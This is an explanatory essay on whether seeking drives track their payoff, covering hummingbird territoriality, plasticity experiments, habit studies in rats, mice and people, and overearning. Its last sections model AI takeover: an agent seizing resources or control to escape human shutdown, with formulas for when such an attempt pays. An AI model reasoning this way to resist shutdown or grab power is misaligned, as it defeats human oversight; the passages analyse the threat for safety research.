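Defending a patch benefits a bird only when the nectar supply is between a lower and an upper threshold. Below the lower threshold, the patch can't support the bird even if no other bird feeds there. Above the upper one, the bird can feed quickly without defending the patch, so chasing rivals wastes energy. Carpenter and MacMillen described both thresholds in a 1976 study of Hawaiian honeycreepers, another group of nectar feeders.

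The best-known field study of these costs is Frank Gill and Larry Wolf's 1975 study of the golden-winged sunbird in the Kenyan highlands. *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (Sridhar, 2020), an interview with Gill, reports that holding a territory benefited the sunbirds when nectar levels were low, but that the costs outweighed the benefits when levels were high. A drive to hold territory regardless of payoff would persist even at high nectar levels. Gill later studied long-billed hermits, hummingbirds that feed along a route of flowers without defending them. He called this behaviour the extreme opposite of territoriality.

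Hummingbirds outside the breeding season fit the same pattern. *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds* (Armstrong, 1987) reports that they hold smaller territories where flowers are denser and change the size when experimenters change the number of flowers. When nectar becomes superabundant, they may stop defending territories.

These patterns leave it unclear whether a bird responds to the food or to the rivals that the food attracts. Eberhard and Ewald (1994), in *Food availability, intrusion pressure and territory size*, tried to separate the two with artificial flowers in California. Each patch was a grid of 20 flowers, 1.5 metres apart, and a timer released sugar water into them. Natural flowers were scarce that summer, so the local Anna's hummingbirds relied almost entirely on the artificial ones. In each of 11 trials, the researchers set up two patches,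 each supplying two to three times what a territory owner needed in a day. At dawn on the third day, they cut the supply to one patch and left the other unchanged. Pairs of observers watched from dawn to dusk on the second and fourth days. They measured territory size by how far from the centre the owner chased intruders, on average.

Before the cut, owners with more intruders defended smaller areas (correlation −0.69). The amount of food had no clear effect of its own, though it varied little at this stage. After the cut, food supplies ranged much more widely, but neither food nor intruders explained territory size across all the patches.

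Eberhard and Ewald split the patches by number of intruders. On the 11 patches with more intruders, owners with more food defended smaller areas (correlation −0.62). On the ten with fewer, the correlation was +0.48, which could easily be chance with so few patches. They suggest that an owner with a rich patch and few rivals gains by intercepting each rival before it reaches the flowers, but that when there are many rivals, a long chase leaves the flowers unguarded against the next one. Consistent with this, owners with more intruders made a larger share of their chases within the patch, both before and after the cut.

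The result about food is tentative because the split came only after the full data had shown no relationship, and it left small groups. The result about intruders is firmer, because Norton and colleagues had earlier increased the number of intruders on black-chinned hummingbirds' territories while holding the food steady, and those territories shrank too. For a given supply of food, these birds defend less territory when defending it takes more effort, so they show the part of context-sensitivity that involves scaling back a pursuit.

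A territory owner that defends more food than it can eat today may still be adjusting its behavior to the payoff. Eberhard and Ewald suggest that when supplies are erratic, spare flowers work as insurance against a shortage. Once the owner has learned that the supply is rich and stable, the spare flowers are worth less to it, and it should match its territory more closely to the food available.

Armstrong's own study concerns birds whose territories did not follow the food. He worked in a meadow in British Columbia where male calliope hummingbirds hold territories through the breeding season. He measured the nectar in flowers on the territories and in undefended areas nearby, and found that the males could have fed faster outside their territories throughout May and June. By June their territories had no profitable flowers left, and the males fed almost entirely elsewhere. In May, while the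 territories still held a fair amount of nectar, he closed off all the profitable flowers on them. The males did not leave, move their territories or expand them.

This drive is insensitive to food. Armstrong thinks the males were after matings, and that they chose places with prominent perches near where females nest. If so, the nectar he removed was not the payoff. But he removed only nectar, so his results would also fit a seasonal urge that ignores all payoffs. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to make a territory useless for mating and see whether the male gave it up.

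### When selection builds in flexibility

Some inherited responses adjust to circumstances and others don't. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (Fawcett and Frankenhuis, 2015) reviews the theory of when selection favours plasticity, the degree to which cues that an organism receives affect its traits, including its behaviour. Selection favours plasticity when the organism is uncertain what conditions it will face, because they change unpredictably and too fast for genetic evolution to keep up, and when it also receives cues that reduce this uncertainty. If conditions barely change, or change on a regular schedule, a fixed response works as well as a plastic one. If they vary unpredictably and there are no useful cues, selection may instead favour parents that produce a mixture of offspring, so that some will suit whatever conditions arise.

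Their example is a study by Carroll and Corneli of soapberry bugs, whose males guard their mates against rivals. In Oklahoma, the climate makes the sex ratio vary unpredictably between generations, and males adjust how much they guard to the ratio they have met in their own lives. In Florida the ratio is more stable, and males guard a fixed amount. When Carroll and Corneli exposed Florida males to varying ratios in the laboratory, the males did not adjust their guarding. The two populations belong to one species and have the same kind of drive, but it varies with the benefit of guarding only in the population whose past sex ratios varied. Like the response of Wilsson's beavers, the Florida males' guarding works in their usual environment but fails when an experimenter changes the conditions.

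Flexible and inflexible individuals can also coexist in a population. Fawcett and Frankenhuis describe a model by Wolf and colleagues in which some animals give up some fitness to assess their surroundings, while others behave the same way everywhere. Each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles into a mixture of both. Nobody has shown that this explains why only some of Brockmann's wasps escaped the loop, but such variation is consistent with the theory.

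A flexible response, such as an inherited ability to learn, still depends on the quality of its cues. Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, tested this with seed beetles, whose females prefer to lay eggs on beans that carry no competitor's eggs. The researchers put each group of females into an arena five times, and each time the beetles had to pass through an area of infested beans to reach a patch of clean ones. Before each run, some groups met clean beans, an accurate cue to what the arena offered. Others met beans far more heavily infested than any in the arena, and a third set met no beans. Females with the accurate cue learned the location of the clean patch faster and chose more carefully where to lay.

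Good choices by the mothers also protected larvae with harmful mutations. Together with other effects of the accurate cue, this weakened natural selection against such mutations by about 30%. Caddy and colleagues fed their measurements into a population model, which implied that beetles in a predictable environment could build up enough harmful mutations to become poor competitors in an unpredictable one. A population can thus come to depend on the cues that guide its flexible behaviour.

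Soapberry bugs show the outcome of selection in Florida and Oklahoma, but the two places may differ in other ways. An experiment can start with the same lineages and change only the conditions. Schaum and Collins (2014), in *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, grew 16 lineages of *Ostreococcus*, a single-celled alga, for 400 generations. They kept some populations at a steady 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide and others at a steady 1,000. For two further sets, they changed the level at random every week, between 430 and 630 in one and between 700 and 1,300 in the other. They measured plasticity as the change in a population's oxygen production when it received extra carbon dioxide.

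In the lower fluctuating regime, plasticity rose in 11 of the 16 lineages, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The average was about 1.7 times the starting level. The higher fluctuating regime produced a similar average increase. At a steady 430, plasticity stayed the same in 12 lineages and rose in four. At a steady 1,000, it appeared to fall in ten, but some of those populations stopped growing when the researchers moved them to the lower level, which prevented a proper measurement of their plasticity.

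The experiment shows that a varying environment can produce flexibility without planning, but it bears only indirectly on drives, because an alga that adjusts its oxygen production isn't seeking anything. It also gives some reason to doubt that this flexibility is limited to past conditions. Schaum and Collins returned algae from both high regimes to 430 parts per million, a level that neither group had experienced for 400 generations. Those from the steady regime grew at a rate of 0.50 a day, even after they had recovered from the initial halt. Those from the fluctuating regime grew at 0.69, about as fast as algae that had lived at 430 all along. Variation within one range had apparently preserved an ability to cope outside it, although 430 was not entirely new, since their ancestors had lived at that level.

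Selected drives tend to track conditions that varied in their bearers' past and came with usable cues, and they tend to fail in conditions that selection never tested. In familiar surroundings, an animal with a conditional drive can do nearly as well as a planner, seeking when it helps and rarely otherwise. In front of a loudspeaker, the same animal may seek every time and gain nothing. A planner that wanted deep water could find the speaker, work out that no water was escaping and leave it alone, if its model of the world included loudspeakers. The planner's advantage is largest in new situations and much smaller in familiar ones, such as when it is compared with a sunbird in a field of flowers the bird knows.

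### The orangutan's lack of ambition

LeCun supported his claim that instrumental subgoals are weak with the example of the orangutan, an intelligent ape that doesn't try to dominate others. In its strongest form, his argument is that orangutans are clever enough to see that power over others would help them get what they want, but they have no hardwired desire for it and don't pursue it. On this argument, reasoning about means must therefore be a weak motive compared with a built-in drive.

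The argument works only if dominance would help an orangutan. LeCun and Zador observe in Scientific American that orangutans live largely solitary lives. An ape that feeds alone has few others to dominate and little to gain from dominating them. Even a perfect planner would not seek dominance there, because it would help in almost no situations. Selection would not favour the drive either, and an ape with a conditional drive would seldom meet the cue that triggers it. The same calm behaviour follows from all three explanations, so it can't show that planned subgoals are weak.

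LeCun and Zador's examples suggest that payoff matters a good deal. They note that male orangutans occasionally fight over access to females. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely and have no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate with receptive females. The sexes hardly differ in intelligence, but they do differ in what they can win by fighting. LeCun and Zador attribute the pattern to testosterone. Testosterone may well produce the behaviour in each male, but that doesn't explain why selection tied fighting to the hormone. A plausible reason is that males who fight can gain access to mates.

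Comparisons across primates also suggest that power between the sexes varies with what force can achieve, though this is a narrower matter than a general wish to dominate. The Sumatran Orangutan Society's *The Myth of the Alpha Male* describes a study of individual contests, which found that males commonly dominate females in species where males are much larger, have several mates, live on the ground or carry weapons such as long canine teeth. Females more often dominate in species that live in trees, where it is easier to flee an attacker. Even within one species, the pattern isn't rigid. The same society's *Study warns against using orangutans to explain human aggression* reports on a 2026 paper by Kralick about male orangutans, whose ways of reproducing are too flexible to sort into two simple types.

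The orangutan does support the main claim of LeCun and Zador's article, that intelligence doesn't bring a taste for domination with it, but Russell never disputed that claim. To support LeCun's claim about weak subgoals, a researcher would need to show that an orangutan could gain something it wanted by controlling others, understood this, and still didn't try.

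## Experiments that take the payoff away

Armstrong could not tell whether his hummingbirds were ignoring the payoff or pursuing a different one, because he did not control what their territories were for. Psychologists avoid this problem with an experiment called outcome devaluation. They teach an animal a new action that earns one particular reward, make that reward worthless, and test whether the animal continues the action.

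*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual experiment. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, it either eats pellets until it is full or eats some and gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick and puts it off the pellets. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

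If pressing still delivered the spoiled pellets, the rat could learn from the results that pressing was a bad idea. With no pellets arriving, it can respond to the change only by combining two things it already knows: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Any rat may press less once the food stops coming, so experimenters compare the rat with others that still like the pellets. A rat that plans should press less than those rats. A habit is a learned response triggered by a situation, whatever its outcome is now worth, so a rat pressing out of habit should press as much as they do.

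### A hundred pellets or five hundred

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods, one for pressing a lever and one for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. The first group pressed less than the second when the lever no longer delivered food. The two aversions were similarly strong, so the difference must have come from what the rats knew about pressing. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, adds that these rats had earned only 100 rewards each.

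In 1982 experiments that Nelson also describes, Adams varied the amount of training. When every press had delivered food in training, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as the controls. The extra training had not stopped them from developing an aversion to the food. When Adams made the lever deliver food again, the overtrained rats with the aversion also pressed less.

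Further groups helped to show what the extra training had changed.

| Training | Presses (approx.) | Rewards earned | Pressed less after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press paid | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Every press paid | 500 | 500 | No |
| Most presses unpaid, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Most presses unpaid, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | No |
| Most presses unpaid, plus many free rewards | 550 | 100 | No |

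Repetition alone can't explain the table, since rats that made 500 presses in two days still adjusted. Rats stopped adjusting when the same work was spread over ten days or when they got free food in the same box. How the food depended on pressing also mattered. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation if more presses earned more food. Rats whose food became available only after some time had passed were not sensitive to it, even with little training. Pressing faster earned those rats little extra food, so they had less evidence that pressing produced it.

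In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) held each mouse's head still so that later studies could watch its brain cells through a microscope. The 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink, which became available again after a varying wait that averaged 30 seconds. The experiment varied only the length of training on this schedule, giving some mice two daily sessions and the others seven.

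Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes to drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had earned. Before another, it could drink the other flavour. In each ten-minute test, pressing the lever delivered nothing. Mice with two days' training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour than after drinking the other (*p* < 0.0001). Mice with seven days' training showed no clear difference (*p* = 0.63).

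Manusky and colleagues also divided each mouse's presses after the earned flavour by its total across both tests. A mouse that pressed 10 times after the earned flavour and 30 times after the other would score 0.25, while a mouse that pressed equally in both tests would score 0.5. The overtrained mice scored significantly closer to 0.5.

They then ran an hour-long test in which the spout gave a free drink every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the wait. A mouse that never pressed could collect about 180 drinks, and one that pressed every 19 seconds would get none. The overtrained mice pressed more and collected fewer drinks than the others, and they still pressed more the next day. This is a more serious failure than ignoring a spoiled reward, because the mice were losing drinks throughout the hour and could have learned from it.

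The overtrained mice still knew what the lever was for and could still plan, but habit had been controlling their pressing. In a further experiment with 39 mice, including controls, Manusky and colleagues used a drug to reduce activity in part of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Overtrained mice given the drug again pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour, and they held back when pressing delayed the drink.

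### Stored and computed values

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, explain these results with two ways of valuing an action. A goal-directed system keeps a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and what each outcome is worth. It computes an action's value from the model when it has to choose, much as Yudkowsky's planner works out the value of penicillin. A habitual system stores one number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt. If the reward comes at once and nothing follows it, the rule is

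new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value).

Suppose a pellet was worth 1 and is now worth −1. Once the model includes the pellet's new worth, the computed value of pressing falls from 1 to −1 in a single step. The stored value stays at 1 because the rat wasn't pressing when the pellets became disgusting.

During the test, each press that earns nothing lowers the stored value by a tenth, so after seven presses it is about 0.48. It falls the same way for a rat that still likes pellets, which is why the two rats behave alike. If the lever delivers spoiled pellets instead, the stored value falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.62, and drops below zero on the seventh press. The stored value can therefore adjust to a change, but only once the rat has experienced it.

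Adams's overtrained rats behaved this way, and *Stimulus control of habits* reports the same pattern in rats that had learned which of two levers to press in response to each signal. Rats with an aversion to the sucrose pellets pressed as much as the controls when pressing produced no pellets, but less once it did.

A brain that could compute every value might still save time by storing some. In Keramati and colleagues' model, the animal computes an action's value only if

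expected gain from knowing the true value > average reward rate × time spent computing.

An animal that earns 0.1 units of reward a second and needs two seconds to think gives up 0.2 units by thinking. Early in training, it doesn't know which action is better, so thinking could easily gain it more than that. After long training, one action has a clearly higher stored value, so the animal can expect to gain less by thinking. In a simulation of this trade-off, devaluing the reward changed behaviour at once when training had lasted 40 trials, but not when it had lasted 240. Similarly, rats new to a maze pause at a fork and look both ways before choosing, and they do so less once they know the maze well.

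The animal uses its stored values to estimate the gain from calculating, but these do not yet reflect that the reward has gone bad. It is therefore most likely to skip the calculation when the calculation would help it. The simulated agent eventually started calculating again. With no rewards coming in, its time was worth less and its stored values drew closer together, so calculating became worthwhile.

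The model also helps explain why extended training doesn't always produce habits. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to perform more than one action for more than one reward, and Nelson reports that these rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after extended training, and in one study became more sensitive. Keramati and colleagues simulated a similar experiment with two levers that earned equally good rewards. Neither lever became the clear favourite, so computing stayed worthwhile. This explanation works best where both levers were available at once, but in most such experiments they weren't. Dickinson and colleagues suggested instead that variety helps a rat keep noticing the connection between what it does and what it gets. On either account, long practice is more likely to produce a habit when the animal has only one thing to do.

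### When a planner misses the change

An animal can fail a devaluation test without having a habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or to do the two in the opposite order. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, half the rats were given an injection that made them sick. The other half got the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

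The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats that had been sick straight away did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, every rat had the injection immediately, and only the half that tasted the sugar again before the test did less of the first action.

Balleine and colleagues think that a rat has to taste the sugar again to learn that it now dislikes sugar. Until then, the early steps of its plan depend on how much it used to like sugar. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues report a similar result for hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Feeding rats more before the test reduced their pressing only if they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

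Much like Yudkowsky's chocolate shopper with the radio off, these rats could act on what a reward was worth, but their information was out of date. An experimenter who measured only the first action, before the rats had tasted the sugar again, would have mistaken planned behavior for habit.

### Five failures in people

In a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. This was still the only published experiment showing that extra training makes people less sensitive to devaluation when de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to show the same effect.

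In de Wit and colleagues' first attempt, 74 Cambridge students used foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, and pressing the left pedal in time prevented it. The right side worked the same way. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students they would get no more shocks there, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that wrist.

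Longer training did not produce stronger habits. The result was the same in a version with loud noises, in a task with rewards and in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's 2009 experiment. Thirty-three practice trials is not many, but those two attempts used the same comparison that had originally worked. De Wit and colleagues also used larger groups than they seemed to need to detect an effect the size of Tricomi's.

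Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found that extra training made no difference. But most participants kept pressing for food they were supposedly sick of, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both teams concluded that a single day on the task was enough to create a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned, so they might have been saving it for later. Some might have stopped eating before they were full, and others might have pressed out of boredom. In each case, the experimenter would mistake goal-directed behavior for a habit.

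Vázquez-Millán and colleagues repeated the experiment with money, and made one of the two rewards cost participants money in the test. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Training time again made no difference, but this time most participants adjusted. Participants were more likely to persist if the devaluation had been less effective for them or if they had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers then reanalyzed Pool's and Gera's data and found that persistence depended on the effectiveness of the devaluation there too, though they hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

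The same doubt applies to animals, since a rat may still want a pellet a little. It is less of a problem for the mouse study. When the dorsolateral striatum was inhibited, the same 45 minutes of drinking made overtrained mice press less, so the drink had lost enough value for them to notice.

People do form habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people respond out of habit when they have to answer very quickly, but choose correctly when they have longer to prepare. Laboratory tasks usually allow plenty of time, which may be why habits rarely show up in them.

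The strength of a devaluation also affects responses to cues. In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) review experiments in which a symbol associated with a reward makes people work harder for that reward. In their own experiment, they used red and yellow lemonade as rewards and spoiled one with a bad-tasting additive. When people had to drink what they earned right after each round, the symbol for the spoiled lemonade no longer made them work harder for it. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the symbol lost its effect in the first round but regained it in the second.

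In another of their experiments, participants earned three currencies. Eder and Dignath made one worthless, doubled the value of another and left the third unchanged. The symbol for the worthless currency lost much of its pull, but the symbol for the doubled one gained none. From results like these, they conclude that insensitivity to outcomes depends on the system that controls habits, which intervenes when the consequences are bad enough, and isn't built into the habits themselves.

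### Chocolates that nobody will eat

People also go on gathering something after they have enough of it, which is closer to the resource-seeking in the argument about AI. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people work and earn beyond their needs even when this makes them less happy. In real life, it is hard to say when anyone has earned too much, because they may be saving for retirement, an emergency or their children. The researchers therefore designed a task that ruled out these reasons.

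Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the experiment. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a short noise like wood being sawed. The noise stood for work. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards, they could eat the chocolates they had earned, but they knew from the start that they would have to leave any uneaten ones behind.

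High earners earned an average of 10.7 chocolates but ate only 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that Hsee's team described the task to a separate group, asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied, and found that the best number was four.

Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, a tendency to work until tired rather than until one has enough. They report that people work about the same amount whatever they earn. The averages imply that the high earners listened to at least 214 noises and the low earners to at least 300. The high earners did work a little less, but 86 noises would have earned all the chocolate they ate.

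A planner who didn't know how hungry they would be might sensibly earn a few spare chocolates. In another study, Hsee and colleagues ruled out this explanation by making extra earnings harmful. Participants earned jokes, which then all appeared on a screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to enjoy them. The ideal number was 6.6 on average. Participants who started straight away earned 11.3. Those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

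A single question removed nearly all the excess, so these people were able to plan but had not thought about the end before they began. Like the overtrained mice, they had the knowledge they needed and weren't using it, although a few minutes of button-pressing is too little practice to call this a habit in the same sense.

The researchers also tested an earning cap, and this time ten noises earned a chocolate. Some participants who reached 12 chocolates saw a message that they couldn't earn any more, while others learned that they could continue. Both groups could keep making the noise. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people with the cap earned less, listened to more music and felt happier. According to Chuniversiteit, a site that summarises research, people with the cap earned about nine chocolates, compared with 15 for those without it, and both groups ate about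 seven.

People with a cap worked less, so enjoyment of pressing doesn't explain why the others kept going. Those without a cap responded to whether pressing earned chocolate, but not to whether they had any use for more. This is a specific gap in context-sensitivity, since someone can stop seeking a resource when it runs out or when the seeking stops working, and still not stop when they have enough.

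In *When enough is not enough*, Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues also found overearning in a laboratory study of 153 participants, and greedier people overearned more. In a second laboratory study, they tested 185 people, 133 of whom returned for another session. Those who returned overearned less the second time, which suggests that they had learned from the first, but they still overearned. *Mind over money* (2026) reports that reminders of money increased overearning, and that people who had just done eight minutes of guided meditation were less affected by the reminders.

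All these tasks are artificial. The participants had little else to do, the work was trivial, and nobody could save anything. Hsee says in Chicago Booth Review that the results don't directly apply to real life, though he thinks people may accumulate money in the same way. Someone who works long hours outside the laboratory may have good reasons that the experiment was designed to remove.

### Habits and inherited drives

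Habits are only an analogy for selected drives, because an animal learns a habit within its lifetime but inherits a drive. Both can fail when a cue no longer goes with the payoff, as happened with Wilsson's beavers. The experiments on habits show that behaviour can persist regardless of its outcome, even in an animal that can plan.

These experiments do not show how long an inherited drive would persist. The value a rat has stored for a food can fall after a few spoiled pellets, but a beaver that builds on dry concrete can't change the rule it inherited, though it might learn to override it. An inherited drive could therefore be more persistent than a habit. It could also be more flexible, as territorial defence is in many nectar-feeding birds. Only experiments on the drive itself can show which is true.

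The overearning studies don't show that evolution gave people an urge to accumulate. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Hsee's team speculate that this urge may be left over from a time when people gathered resources to survive. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* similarly describes the urge to acquire and stockpile as an adaptation to scarcity that still operates amid plenty. This is plausible, but the experiments measured only adults' button presses. People who had learned at school or work to keep going until they were tired would have behaved the same way, and so would people who weren't thinking about how much chocolate they could eat.

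## When gathering more resources pays a planner

Hsee's volunteers earned more chocolate than they could eat because few of them had considered how much was enough, whereas a planner does consider this. Pessimists reply to LeCun that most goals call for more resources than the planner currently has, so even a planner that tracks its payoff perfectly will spend much of its time gathering them.

Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its search, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that the robot has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro listed space, time, matter and free energy as the resources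 that help with almost every goal.

Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to gather vast resources even without the social motives, such as status and finding a mate, that explain much of why people often gather far more than they need. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything an agent might want, including faster computers, backups and defences. Gathering more would also take little effort once the agent had built and launched one self-replicating spacecraft, because the spacecraft's copies could gradually colonise much of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to guard it and to calculate better ways of running it.

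*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves part of this argument. Extra options cannot lower the best expected value an agent can achieve, as long as the old options remain available and keep their value, because the agent can ignore the new ones. But the gain may be zero, and in practice acquiring things takes time and may provoke a response. Whether acquisition is worthwhile therefore depends on the agent's goal and surroundings, and three examples with invented numbers show how much these matter.

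### Time to earn it back

In the first illustration, an agent makes one unit per step and wants to make as many as it can before a deadline. At any point, it can stop production for ten steps to double its rate. With 15 steps left, doubling would leave it five steps at two units each, for a total of 10 units instead of 15, so the agent keeps producing.

With 100 steps left, the best plan is to double the rate eight times. This takes 80 steps, and the agent then makes 256 units a step for the remaining 20. It produces 5,120 units, while an agent that never invested would produce 100.

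Another doubling increases total output whenever more than 20 steps remain. With 30 left, for example, the agent would get 20 steps at twice the rate, which would produce as much as 40 steps at the present rate. With exactly 20 left, doubling makes no difference to the total, so a ninth doubling would also give 5,120 units. The agent stops investing once it has nothing to gain from it, so it is fully context-sensitive, yet it spends 80 of its 100 steps investing. With 1,000 steps, it would spend 980. An agent with a blind drive to invest would continue to the end and produce nothing, but anyone competing with either agent for resources would see no difference between them until the last 20 steps.

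The example favours the pessimists because doubling never gets harder. If the first doubling instead took ten steps, the second 20 and the third 30, the agent would do best to stop after three and produce 320 units. It would still spend 60 of its 100 steps acquiring resources.

Impatience can prevent investment even without a deadline. Suppose the agent runs forever but values output at each step a fixed percentage less than output one step earlier. Doubling means waiting ten steps for twice the output, so the agent gains only if it values output ten steps away more than half as much as output now. This is true if it discounts by less than about 6.7% a step.

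Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate would discourage investments that are slow to pay off, but he argues that discounting wouldn't stop an agent that had already begun to expand through space. The speed of light limits how fast the agent's resources can grow, so exponential discounting eventually outpaces the growth. The agent would still carry on, because it discounts the resources needed to launch a future probe by the same factor as the resources the probe will bring.

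### Goals that can be finished

An agent that wants as many units as possible can always use one more. Other goals, such as Bostrom's order for 32 paperclips, are satiable, meaning an agent can achieve them completely. The second illustration tests how long an agent given that order would keep checking its work.

Let the finished job be worth 1. After the first check, the chance that something is wrong is 0.1, and each further check divides it by ten.

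| Check | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain from this check |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Fourth | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

If each check subtracts 0.001 from the agent's objective, the agent stops after three, because the fourth would add only 0.0009. With a penalty ten times smaller, it makes four checks, and with one a million times smaller, it makes nine. Diminishing returns end the checking only if there is some penalty, however small, because the gain from another check never reaches zero.

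A busy agent gives up other work when it runs another check, but an agent that has already made its 32 paperclips may have no other use for its time or energy. Any deterrent to further checks then has to come from a designer who writes a penalty into the objective, or from other people who might interfere with an agent that takes too much.

After three checks, all the resources in the universe could improve the agent's expected result by at most 0.001. With so little to gain, the risk of interference could strongly deter it from gathering more. For example, it would turn down a galaxy if taking it brought a 1% risk of losing the paperclips.

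### When taking resources might fail

Zador relied on this kind of deterrence when he warned that people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he added that people might build well-armed "protector robots" just to stop other robots from killing humans. He thought an attack would hardly ever be the best plan, and compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a valid but unnatural solution.

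Russell replied that he had described a specific case in which switching off the human was optimal, and that Zador was changing the case. He also didn't welcome the protector robots, remarking that the National Rifle Association would approve of them. Bengio took him to mean that such robots would be armed and could also be misaligned.

Neither of them asked how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack. In the third illustration, an agent can try to seize resources, and if it fails, it ends up with nothing. Trying pays when

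chance of failure < 1 − (value without the resources ÷ value with them).

Suppose the agent has a 0.90 chance of finishing its job without extra resources and a 0.99 chance with them. It should try to get them only if the chance that the attempt fails is below about 9%. Another agent expects to make 10 units without the resources and 100 with them. It should try as long as the chance of failure is below 90%.

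Zador is therefore right about a robot with one coffee to deliver. If it faces a 5% chance of shutdown, a 5% chance that an attack fails is enough to deter it from attacking. His argument is much weaker for Olds's stock trader, which might multiply its earnings many times over. Russell is right about the case he described, because the button in that case always works.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that the classic arguments for AI takeover often assume an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failing, and it can probably find a method that avoids anything it dislikes doing, so even a small benefit from power is enough to make takeover worthwhile. For a weaker AI, Carlsmith says, the decision also depends on how good its best peaceful option is,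 how much it objects to the steps involved in a takeover, and how bad failure would be.

He compares it to an employee with an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company. She has to consider how much she likes her job, whether she is willing to lie and steal, what life on the run would be like and what happens if the police catch her. Failure may be worse for her than ending up with nothing. If failure were as bad for the 100-unit agent as success would be good, its limit would fall from 90% to 45%.

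Other models assume that the planner will succeed and focus on what it gives up to do so. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an agent that earns one unit of reward per step until humans switch it off, which they do with a fixed probability at each step. The agent can end that risk by taking control, which always succeeds but carries a one-time penalty.

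| Discount per step | Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 48.75 units |
| 10% | 10% | 3.74 units |
| 50% | 50% | None, even if takeover is free |

Allowing for failure changes the first row considerably. By Saklakov's figures, the patient agent expects about 50 units if it cooperates and 99 after a free takeover. By the formula from the third illustration, the highest chance of failure it would accept is about 49%, so an agent more likely to fail than succeed would cooperate. If the chance of humans switching it off were only 0.1% a step, it would expect about 91 units from cooperating, and an 8% chance of failure would deter it. In this model, the agent gains only safety from taking control. If it also gained resources that raised its output, it would accept a greater risk.

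### Making large prizes less attractive

The 100-unit agent tolerates so much risk because it values the hundredth unit as much as the first. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional amount of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A modest payment from people could then be enough to persuade a misaligned AI not to rebel.

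*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for this attitude, where the utility of *x* dollars is −*e*^(−0.01*x*). Suppose an AI can either take a certain $500 or try to seize $1 million and get nothing if it fails. An AI that maximises expected dollars would try even with a 99.9% chance of failure. An AI that follows the formula would refuse if the chance of failure were above about 0.7%. But Forethought accepts that payment won't work on "AIs powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success".

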